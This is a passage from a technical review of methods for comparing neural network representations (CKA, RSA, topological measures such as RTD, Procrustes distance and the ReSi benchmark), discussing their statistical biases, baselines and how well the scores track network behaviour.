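Lin and Kriegeskorte propose topological RSA, which lies between these approaches, in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. It keeps RSA's table of distances but transforms the entries before comparing the tables. Distances below a lower threshold become 0, those above an upper threshold become 1, and those in between increase linearly from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are far enough apart, this is ordinary RSA. If they nearly coincide, the table records only which inputs are neighbours. With thresholds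 of 2 and 3, the distances in A become 0, 1 and 1, those in B become 1, 0 and 1, and the correlation between the tables changes from −0.85 to −0.5.

Like RTD, topological RSA matches inputs, but it computes no barcode. Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether it could identify which layer of a network had produced some noisy data, using other networks trained from different starting weights as references. They ran a similar test on brain regions across people. Their transformed tables were robust to noise and to differences between individuals, and still distinguished layers and regions well. Removing much of the detail in small and large distances therefore need not make layers hard to identify, but the network's computation may still depend on that detail.

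### Tests on artificial point clouds

Barannikov and colleagues tested RTD on point clouds whose structure they controlled, and Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the tests with RTD-Lite. In the cluster test, they drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and compared this cloud with versions split into between 2 and 12 clusters arranged around a circle. In the ring test, they arranged 500 points on one to five concentric circles and compared the five-ring version with every version, including itself. The table uses Kendall's rank correlation to show how well the order of the scores followed the number of clusters or rings.

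| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RTD-Lite | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |

RTD did best overall, but IMD did equally well on rings without matching the inputs. The ring test has only five comparisons, so a correlation of 0.8 means one of the ten pairs of scores was in the wrong order.

RTD-Lite ranked the cluster comparisons in exactly the reverse order, so it rated one cluster as more similar to twelve clusters than to two. Tulchinskii and colleagues count this as a success because the correlation has a large absolute value, and suggest that many clusters around a circle start to resemble a single cluster. But a researcher who didn't already know the correct order would draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Wang and Hu found the same reversal, while SRTD and NTS ranked the comparisons correctly.

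These tests were also designed around what persistence-based measures track. Two point clouds count as less similar the more their numbers of clusters or rings differ. CKA depends on where the points lie, so its poor result confirms that it measures something else. That result doesn't show which measure is more useful for networks.

### Tests on trained networks

Tulchinskii and colleagues also ran the layer-matching test on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. RTD and RTD-Lite both identified the corresponding layer in 98% of cases, and CKA in 96%. CKA had reached 99.3% on a different network in the original test by Kornblith and colleagues, so the two-point difference is no evidence that RTD and RTD-Lite match layers better.

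Wang and Hu examined the full pattern of similarity scores between layers, not just which layer was closest, in ten small eight-layer convolutional networks, averaging over all 45 pairs of networks. With CKA, RSA and NTS, similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart. With the RTD family it didn't, and in some cases the first layer seemed closer to the last than a middle layer did. Wang and Hu attribute this to the lack of normalisation and the arbitrary choice of the 90th percentile. RTD can therefore be good at finding a matching layer but unreliable for judging how far apart two different layers are.

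NTS and the RTD family also showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which averages each filter's output over all positions in the image. CKA and RSA showed no such break. Wang and Hu interpret this break as a change in function that geometric measures miss. The architecture changes there, but they did not test whether the break corresponds to any change in what the network can do with the information.

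The original RTD experiments provide the most direct link between RTD and network behaviour. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, reports that RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, and that RTD between a layer's current and final state fell during training. It also says the relation to disagreement needs more experiments. Even a strong correlation could arise because RTD and disagreement both depend on something else, such as how well each network has been trained.

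In *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022) also examined the relation between topology and CKA, but their barcodes describe the images rather than the layers. They trained some networks on the original images and others on persistence images, which are fixed-size pictures that encode a barcode. One dataset contained the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, which have one, zero and two holes. The other contained photographs of banded, bubbly and veined textures.

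CKA was generally lower between networks trained on different kinds of input than between those trained on the same kind. The differences were much smaller when McGuire and colleagues used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, as Csiszárik and colleagues had done. At some middle layers of the convolutional networks trained on digits, the early layers of a persistence-image network worked as well with the late layers of an ordinary image network as with those of another persistence-image network.

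McGuire and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on ordinary images may pick up some topological features on their own, but they consider it possible that persistence images contain some non-topological information. Each of their comparisons covers only three or four pairs of networks, and the networks trained on ordinary images were generally more accurate, which makes the stitching results harder to interpret. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that one network's later layers may be able to use the other's representation even when the CKA score is low.

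### Tests on language models

The evidence on language models is recent and comes mainly from two sets of experiments. In one, Tulchinskii and colleagues compared the base version of LLaMA2-7B with the version Meta had trained further for chat. They ran 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 dialogues through both, treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a point, and computed RTD-Lite for each of the 32 layers. The scores for texts and dialogues were similar up to layer 15. The gap then widened, and from layer 24 it exceeded two standard deviations.

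Tulchinskii and colleagues take this as support for the idea that further training significantly changes only the weights of later layers. Świder found a similar pattern in image networks, where the pretrained and further-trained versions diverged from the middle layers onwards. But RTD-Lite measures activations, and the activations at layer 24 depend on the weights of every earlier layer, so the effects of small changes in early weights could accumulate across layers. The raw scores for the texts and dialogues are also not directly comparable, because the number of bars grows with the number of tokens, and the texts averaged 320 tokens while the dialogues averaged 181.

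Wang and Hu compared 17 language models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, using the activations for the last token in the sixth layer. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, so it hardly distinguished between model families. NTS scores were more spread out. CKA was also low between a DeepSeek model and its parent family, Qwen2.5, while NTS-E was high.

This is a promising result for tracing model descent, but it depends on choices that favoured NTS. Wang and Hu picked the sixth layer because it distinguished the models best. They also standardised the activations before computing NTS, and without that step the scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. They do not describe the same step for CKA. CKA is sensitive to a few high-variance components, so standardising could have changed its scores too. Some of the difference between the measures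 may therefore come from the preprocessing.

SRTD-Lite and NTS gave conflicting results on the same pair of models. SRTD-Lite measured a discrepancy of 80 between the DeepSeek model and its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 47 between InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different families. Wang and Hu attribute such results to a few very long bars that dominate the total, and they did find a single dominant bar on another dataset. That explanation does not fit this case, because the three longest bars add up to only about 1.8 of the 80.

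The individual bars may be more useful than the total because each one can be traced to particular inputs. The longest bar between the DeepSeek model and its parent comes from two questions about which relatives people may not marry, one about Canada and one about the UK. Both questions have the same answer. A researcher could examine how each model handles that pair, which a single CKA score would not identify. Wang and Hu did not test whether such differences affect the models' outputs.

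## When is a similarity score misleading?

The worked examples so far use three to six inputs to keep the arithmetic short. A real comparison needs far more, because unrelated layers can get high scores when there are few inputs.

### Too few inputs

Suppose two layers, each with p neurons, output independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can estimate their linear CKA on n inputs from the typical entries of their Gram matrices K and L.

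1. Each diagonal entry is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive. It averages 0, with a variance of p.
2. When we add up the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the off-diagonal ones cancel on average. The n diagonal products remain, and their total is about np².
3. When we compare K with itself, nothing cancels. The diagonal contributes np² and the roughly n² other entries contribute about p each, so the total is np² + n²p. The same holds for L.
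4. CKA is therefore about np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p).

A similarity score can be misleadingly high when the layers are wide and the inputs are few. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons each score about 0.91 on 100 inputs, 0.50 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. For unrelated layers of widths p and q compared on n inputs, the score expected by chance is √(p/(n + p)) · √(q/(n + q)), which rises as either layer gets wider.

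Two unrelated layers have a mean squared CCA of about p/n by chance, where p is the number of neurons in the first layer and n is the number of inputs. After centring, the first layer spans p of the remaining n − 1 dimensions, so a random direction from the second layer has on average p/(n − 1) of its squared length in that span. With 1,000 neurons, the score expected by chance is 0.10 on 10,000 inputs and 0.50 on 2,000.

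Neurons in real layers are correlated, which lowers the chance level of CKA. In the formula, p becomes the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of one principal component. This ratio equals p if all components have the same variance, and approaches 1 if one component has nearly all the variance. A layer of 1,000 neurons with a participation ratio of 20 has a chance level of 0.17 on 100 inputs. The chance level of CCA does not fall in this way, because CCA ignores variance.

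*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed how this bias affects comparisons with brains. The study compared two image networks with fMRI scans of people viewing 720 images and with magnetic recordings (MEG) for 1,854 images. Standard CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. With real brain data, it rose from layer to layer in both networks, but it rose in much the same way when the data was shuffled so that rows were matched to the wrong images. Correctly ordered fMRI data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data, and for MEG there was no difference.

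Shuffled recordings and random numbers got different scores, which Murphy and colleagues suggest is because standard CKA partly responds to a general structure of brain data. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that brain recordings probably have a lower participation ratio than random numbers of the same shape, and therefore a different chance level.

### Removing the bias

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which compare each input with itself. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match:

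HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with zero diagonals. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in place of each HSIC in the usual ratio. It is close to 0 on average for unrelated layers, and it can be negative.

Using debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues got scores of zero for random and shuffled data, small positive scores for fMRI, and no positive scores for MEG. They also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas best match early network layers and later areas match later layers. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, shuffled pairs of layers with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons had a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 on 25,000 inputs.

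Debiasing does not remove random error, so a score from only four inputs is hardly worth reporting with or without it. On four photographs, the two-neuron layers A and B have a standard CKA of 0.28 and a debiased CKA of −0.85.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA and squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimator. They give an unbiased estimator for a related quantity, the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices after dividing each by its number of neurons. The bound on this estimator's error does not worsen as the inputs become more complex. But the distance depends on the scale of the activations, and they do not claim that it is a better measure in general.

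Brain recordings have a second bias, because they capture only some of the neurons. The denominator of CKA compares each system with itself, and this comparison is inflated because it includes each sampled neuron compared with itself. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that CKA is therefore too low on average when it is corrected only for the limited sample of inputs. The paper's approximation gives a score of about 0.51 for two identical systems with a participation ratio of 50 if researchers record 50 neurons from each. This bias does not arise when researchers record every neuron of an artificial layer and want to compare only those neurons.

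### The permutation baseline

Shuffling can estimate the chance level of any measure that matches inputs, including those without a debiased formula. We compute the score s, then shuffle the rows of one representation and recompute the score, say, 999 times. If k of the shuffled scores are at least as high as s, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

For A and B, the 24 possible orders of the photographs produce only three CKA values, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.71, each equally often. The correct order gives 0.28, the lowest of the three, so the score is not evidence that A and B are even weakly similar.

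Shuffling the rows of one layer's activation matrix, where each row is one input, and recomputing the similarity score gives a baseline. Shuffling preserves each layer's width, principal component variances and extreme values, and changes only which rows are paired across the two layers. A score well above the baseline shows that the layers are related in some way specific to the inputs. Researchers have used such baselines to reassess claims that separately trained networks converge.

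The baseline doesn't show where the relation comes from, which may be the raw inputs, shared labels or one extreme input that both layers place far from the rest. Shuffling also requires the rows to be interchangeable. Neighbouring words in a text are not interchangeable, and shuffling them individually can make the baseline too low, so it is safer to shuffle whole texts. Xiong and colleagues add that an empirical baseline does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of inputs or neurons.

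### A few extreme inputs or directions

A large sample does not protect CKA from outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with a copy of itself in which they had moved some of the inputs a distance c in one direction. If ρ is the share of inputs left in place, then as c grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √(participation ratio),

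where m is the mean activation vector of the inputs left in place, and x is any input's centred activation vector before the move.

This happens because CKA weights components by their variance. Moving the inputs creates a component that separates them from the rest, and its variance grows with c² until this component outweighs all the others in the copy. The score then depends almost entirely on how strongly the original layer separates the same two groups.

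The limit is the same whether we move one input or all the others, because only their relative position matters. Suppose we move one of 10,000 inputs, its original activation vector has a typical length, and the participation ratio is 100. The limit is then about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

A single outlier has to be very far away to have this effect. Its component is as large as the largest original one only when c is about √n times that component's standard deviation, or 100 standard deviations for 10,000 inputs. If a tenth of the inputs move together, c needs to be only about 3.3 standard deviations. A shifted class is therefore a more realistic concern than a single outlier.

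Davari and colleagues tested how CKA responds to moving the representations of one class or one image in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images. When they moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving a single image also lowered CKA greatly, but the image had to move much farther.

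They then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original accuracy was 85.9%, and they could make all layers look similar at 85.5% accuracy or dissimilar at 85.4%. They also made the heat map of scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the high-similarity version, training had moved part of one class away from the rest, as the theorem suggests, although they hadn't specified how training should change the scores. They could also remove the block structure that often appears in the heat maps of wide networks.

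These experiments show that CKA can vary widely with little change in accuracy. They do not show that ordinary training produces such extreme cases, and Davari and colleagues say these may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

Even without outliers, noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that share a k-dimensional signal, one of which also has strong, irrelevant noise spread over many neurons. Their CKA is then at most on the order of √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. For a five-dimensional signal and 500 inputs, this is about 0.1.

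A simple check is to remove the most extreme inputs, or the largest component, and see how much the score changes. Nearest-neighbour overlap is another useful check, because moving one input changes only its own list of neighbours and the lists of the few inputs that had it as a neighbour. Procrustes similarity gives large components less weight, but they can still distort it. In the example with 10,000 inputs, its limit is about 0.01.

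### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. When two networks are compared, this similarity appears in both Gram matrices, even if neither network has learned anything.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10. Small-sample bias may account for part of both scores, since they were computed with the standard estimator on only 20 images.

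They correct for this by removing the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs predict. They fit K ≈ αK⁰ by linear regression, where K⁰ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, and keep the remainder K − αK⁰. They do the same for L, remove any negative eigenvalues from both remainders so that they are valid Gram matrices, and compute CKA. This deconfounded score was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair.

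In a larger experiment, they tested whether a network trained on ImageNet was more similar to networks trained on CIFAR-10 than random networks were to each other. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, CKA detected this greater similarity in none of the 50 trained pairs, while the deconfounded score detected it in all of them. When they made the random networks by shuffling the trained weights instead, CKA detected it in all the pairs in the third block and 28% in the fourth. The advantage of deconfounding therefore depends partly on how the random networks are made. From the fifth block on, neither score detected it in more than a few pairs.

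Deconfounding matters most when the comparisons use different datasets. Cui and colleagues trained copies of a language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then measured how similar each copy was to the original on text in that copy's language. They expected greater similarity for languages closer to English, the largest part of the original training data. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.23, and deconfounding raised it to 0.72. In a test of whether similarity predicts accuracy on corrupted images, the improvement was negligible, from 0.139 to 0.145.

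The regression correction is expected to make little difference when all comparisons use the same dataset. It can also remove too much. If two networks have both learned to preserve a relation that already exists in the inputs, the correction removes that similarity.

An untrained network of the same design is a more direct control. If it scores as high as a trained one, the inputs and the architecture are enough to explain the score. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels, and found high CKA in the early layers in both cases. But the three networks' filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on their activations showed that their features were not equally useful.

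If two trained layers score well above the untrained control, they must share something that training produced. But they may separate the same classes without computing them in the same way, and comparing them with the control can't rule this out.

### Optimising for a high score

Some researchers train networks to resemble brain recordings by including CKA in the training objective. Nathan Cloos and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, investigated what such a score guarantees. They adjusted random noise step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could read task variables from the adjusted data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

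On one of the five datasets, CKA between the artificial data and the real recordings came close to 1, but a classifier still decoded the task variable less accurately from the artificial data. Linear regression had the same problem when used without regularisation or held-out data. The artificial data matched the recordings' small principal components only when CKA was very high, so it could easily lack a task variable encoded in one of those components.

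Cloos and colleagues found no general threshold for a good score. They recorded the score on each measure when the classifier had recovered 90% of the available task information. On a single dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. For the Procrustes angle, rescaled so that 1 means identical, a score above 0.5 was enough on one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

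When the two measures were optimised together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse, so Procrustes was the stricter target in that experiment. Data built to maximise a score are not typical of trained networks, so the experiment shows what kinds of data can score highly, but not how often a high score is misleading. The risk is greatest when the same score is used both to train a network and to judge whether the training succeeded. Using a measure that was not part of the training, or testing directly for the task variables, avoids this circularity.

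### Choosing the inputs and categories

Before computing a similarity score, researchers have to choose which inputs to include and, if they average inputs into categories, which categories to use. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much these choices matter for vowels, where an independent standard exists. Vowels have a known arrangement, given by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can measure from a recording.

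The study used RSA to compare this arrangement with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The median correlation was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks. The comparison of interest was between the pretrained models and the spectral features, whose medians differed by 0.05.

The answer depended heavily on the choice of vowels. When Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories at random, the measured lead differed by 0.146 on average between two draws, although the lead was only 0.0545. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average lead by just 0.005. Some of the variation between draws must be sampling error, because five categories provide only ten pairwise distances. But restricting the draws to sets of vowels spread out about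 as widely as those of real languages removed only a fifth of the variation.

Other choices favoured some systems over others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. In Polish, the one language where the spectral features were ahead, excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each model's best layer also helped models with many layers, and Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46% of the reported margin to this selection.

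The ranking of the representations was more robust than the size of the lead. The table gives the rank correlation between the English rankings of the same representations before and after a change. The second column leaves out the untrained controls and other reference representations.

| Change | All 27 representations | 16 trained and spectral representations |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of 20 vowel categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
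| Another set of 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Another set of 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or more categories, changing the vowels therefore affected the ranking less than changing the measure did. The pretrained models also stayed ahead on average under RSA, CKA and Procrustes. But the ranking of languages by overall score did not hold up when Khaous and Wisniewski changed how they computed distances. The old and new rankings correlated at only 0.43.

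The result for vowel sets comes from English alone, the only language in the sample with 28 categories, and these effects may differ in size for images or text. Most comparisons between network layers also treat each input as a separate row, so only the choice of inputs can affect them. Researchers can address this by listing their inputs and categories and repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices.

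### What error bars cover

An error bar shows how much a score varies when researchers repeat one part of the procedure. Repeating the measurement with new inputs shows whether the sample is large enough. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores from most versions of CKA stabilized at 10,000 ImageNet images, while the version using an RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth needed 30,000. Training several networks from different starting weights shows whether the result holds beyond one pair of networks. An error bar from one of these tests doesn't include the variation measured by the other, or the variation from changing the dataset or categories.

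The usual way to estimate variation across inputs is the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the existing inputs with replacement. When the neurons are also a sample, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling both. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when their distance measure is at or near zero, so they suggest other methods in that case, such as a permutation test.

Bootstrapping the inputs also makes debiased CKA scores too high on average. A bootstrap sample contains some inputs more than once, and the estimator does not remove comparisons between duplicates because they lie off the diagonal of the similarity matrix. The spread of the resampled scores is still useful for estimating uncertainty, but their average should not replace the original score.

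Error bars do not measure bias. If we repeatedly drew 100 new inputs for the two random layers of 1,000 neurons, standard CKA would be close to 0.91 every time, so the error bar would be narrow even though the layers are unrelated.

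## Do similarity scores track what networks do?

A measure can have sensible mathematical properties and still be unrelated to how networks behave. To test for this, researchers need a standard that does not come from another similarity score. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two ways to get one.

Grounding by prediction tests a similarity measure against the networks' outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their representations probably differ too, so the measure should score them as less similar. In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks that should differ in a known way, and the measure should score networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues is an example of grounding by design, since it assumes that corresponding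 layers are alike.

Both approaches rest on assumptions that can fail. Outputs may differ only because the final classifiers differ, and networks trained in different ways may not have learned what the researchers intended.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced grounding by prediction in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. They wanted measures to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. They judged function largely by probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations. They then tested whether each measure gave larger distances between representations whose probe accuracies differed more.

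CKA weights components by their variance, so it can be a poor guide to what a probe can recover. It hardly changes when a small component is lost, even if a probe needs that component, and it falls when a large component shrinks, even if a linear probe can still recover all the information.

Ding and colleagues ran such tests on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the random starting weights and deleted principal components. CKA was not sensitive enough to the deletions, while PWCCA reacted too strongly to changes in the starting weights. Procrustes distance did best overall, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes its advantage over the other two as consistent. However, Ding and colleagues tested few measures and mostly judged function by accuracy, so two networks that make different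 mistakes could count as functionally alike.

### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. All the networks are classifiers, and all the tests except the last use only the final hidden layer.

| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to networks whose accuracies differ more |
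| Output difference | Give lower similarity to networks whose individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomisation | Separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random ones |
| Shortcuts | Separate networks by how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gave away the label |
| Augmentation | Separate networks by how heavily their training inputs were altered |
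| Layer distance | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in one network |

The first two tests use ten networks per dataset that differ only in their random seed, and their result is the rank correlation across the 45 pairs. The next three use groups of five networks, and measures are scored on how well they pick out pairs from the same group. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of pairs that are from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups and 0.17 for five. The last test also uses a rank correlation.

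The table shows results for one network and dataset in each domain: GraphSAGE on Flickr, BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Higher values are always better.

| Test and domain | PWCCA | SVCCA | Procrustes (normalised) | CKA | RSA | Jaccard | RTD | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, graphs | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy, language | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
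| Accuracy, vision | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Outputs, graphs | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Outputs, language | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Outputs, vision | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Random labels, graphs | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Random labels, language | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
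| Random labels, vision | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts, graphs | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Shortcuts, language | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Shortcuts, vision | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, graphs | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Augmentation, language | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
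| Augmentation, vision | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Layer distance, graphs | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Layer distance, language | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Layer distance, vision | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

No measure is best in every domain. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose, is the best for vision, and neighbourhood measures also do well on graphs. Normalised Procrustes distance is consistently in the top half, which fits the earlier result by Ding and colleagues. Klabunde and colleagues suggest choosing measures by domain, but each domain has only two or three datasets, so this advice may not hold for new datasets.

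The two topological measures, RTD and IMD, form one of the weaker families, as do CCA-based measures and descriptive statistics. RTD's results are unusually uneven. It was the only one of the 24 measures to separate the augmentation groups perfectly for the graph network, but it did poorly on layer distance in BERT. The first RTD experiments found that it correlated well with how often predictions disagree. That finding does not seem to generalise, since RTD's correlation with output differences in these examples was negative for graphs and images.

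No measure predicted accuracy differences well. The highest correlation in any of the three examples was 0.42, for distance correlation, a measure similar to CKA that uses plain distances instead of squared ones. The low correlations may reflect the test more than the measures, because networks that differ only in their seed tend to have very similar accuracies, so there is little difference to predict.

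Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to the same overall size. On the graph network, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without.

### Comparing whole networks

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report new best results on parts of ReSi with measures based on diffusion geometry, which describes data by a random walk between nearby points. They convert a layer's centred Gram matrix C into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another:

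P = (1/N)11ᵀ + αC,

where the constant α is small enough to keep every entry non-negative. Each row adds up to 1, because the rows of C add up to 0. Computing CKA from P gives the same score as before, since CKA removes both the constant part and the scale.

This form lets us take several steps of the walk. The matrix power Pᵗ gives the probabilities after t steps, and multi-scale CKA compares these powers. The product of the constant part and C is zero, so Pᵗ = (1/N)11ᵀ + αᵗCᵗ, and each eigenvalue λ of the Gram matrix becomes λᵗ. Multi-scale CKA therefore gives large components even more weight than ordinary CKA does. This can help if the small components are mostly noise, but it makes the measure even less sensitive to small components that matter.

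Another version multiplies the matrices of several layers of the same network before comparing networks. Two inputs are then strongly connected only if some chain of inputs links them from layer to layer, so relations that appear in only one layer tend to weaken.

Comparing whole networks is a different task from comparing layers. Two networks may develop the same relations at different depths, so comparing layers at equal depth would underestimate what they share. Researchers often avoid this by comparing every pair of layers and keeping the highest score, but one matching pair is little evidence about the rest of the network. A combined score uses all the chosen layers but can't identify which ones correspond. It also uses more data than the measures that ReSi applies to the final hidden layer alone, so a better result doesn't necessarily mean a better formula.

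Khandait and Gerken claim the best results for correlation with accuracy and output differences in language and vision, and on a test with unfamiliar data. They do not claim to lead on every ReSi test.

### Agreement with behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks, some of them untrained, on 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and compared the classifiers' decisions in nine ways, such as whether they got the same images wrong. They then correlated these behavioural similarities between pairs of networks with the similarity scores from each representational measure.

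| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear regression probably does poorly because it is too flexible. It can predict the activations of untrained networks well from those of trained ones, so its score hardly separates the two. Bo and colleagues measured this separation with d′, which is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread. The d′ for trained against untrained networks was 3.73 with Procrustes, but only 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with regression.

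Every behavioural measure also clearly separated trained from untrained networks. Some of the similarity measures' correlation with behaviour may therefore come from this one easy distinction, so a similarity measure could score well without tracking subtler differences between trained networks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested coarse distinctions.

A different measure, soft matching distance, separated architectures best, with a d′ of 1.61. But the behavioural measures barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, reaching a d′ of at most 0.61. A measure that detects how a network was built may therefore be detecting something that hardly affects the network's decisions.

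*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) judges similarity measures by how well they separate families of networks. It groups 35 vision networks, all trained on the same ImageNet data, into families by architecture and training method. RSA separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95, followed by CKA (3.91), soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (2.96), regression (2.09), PWCCA (1.55) and SVCCA (1.02). Among the measures that fit one layer to the other, those that allow more flexible transformations separated the families less well.

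Wu and colleagues then combined all the measures with similarity network fusion, a method from genetics that strengthens links between networks when several measures support them. This raised d′ to 12.42, while averaging the measures did not help in the same way. The fusion relies on each network's five nearest neighbours and suppresses weak links, which tends to make existing groups more compact. Some of the gain could therefore come from the procedure rather than from better information about the networks. A combined score is also harder to interpret, and Wu and colleagues recommend the individual measures for finding out which property two networks share.

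### Scores as agreement between readouts

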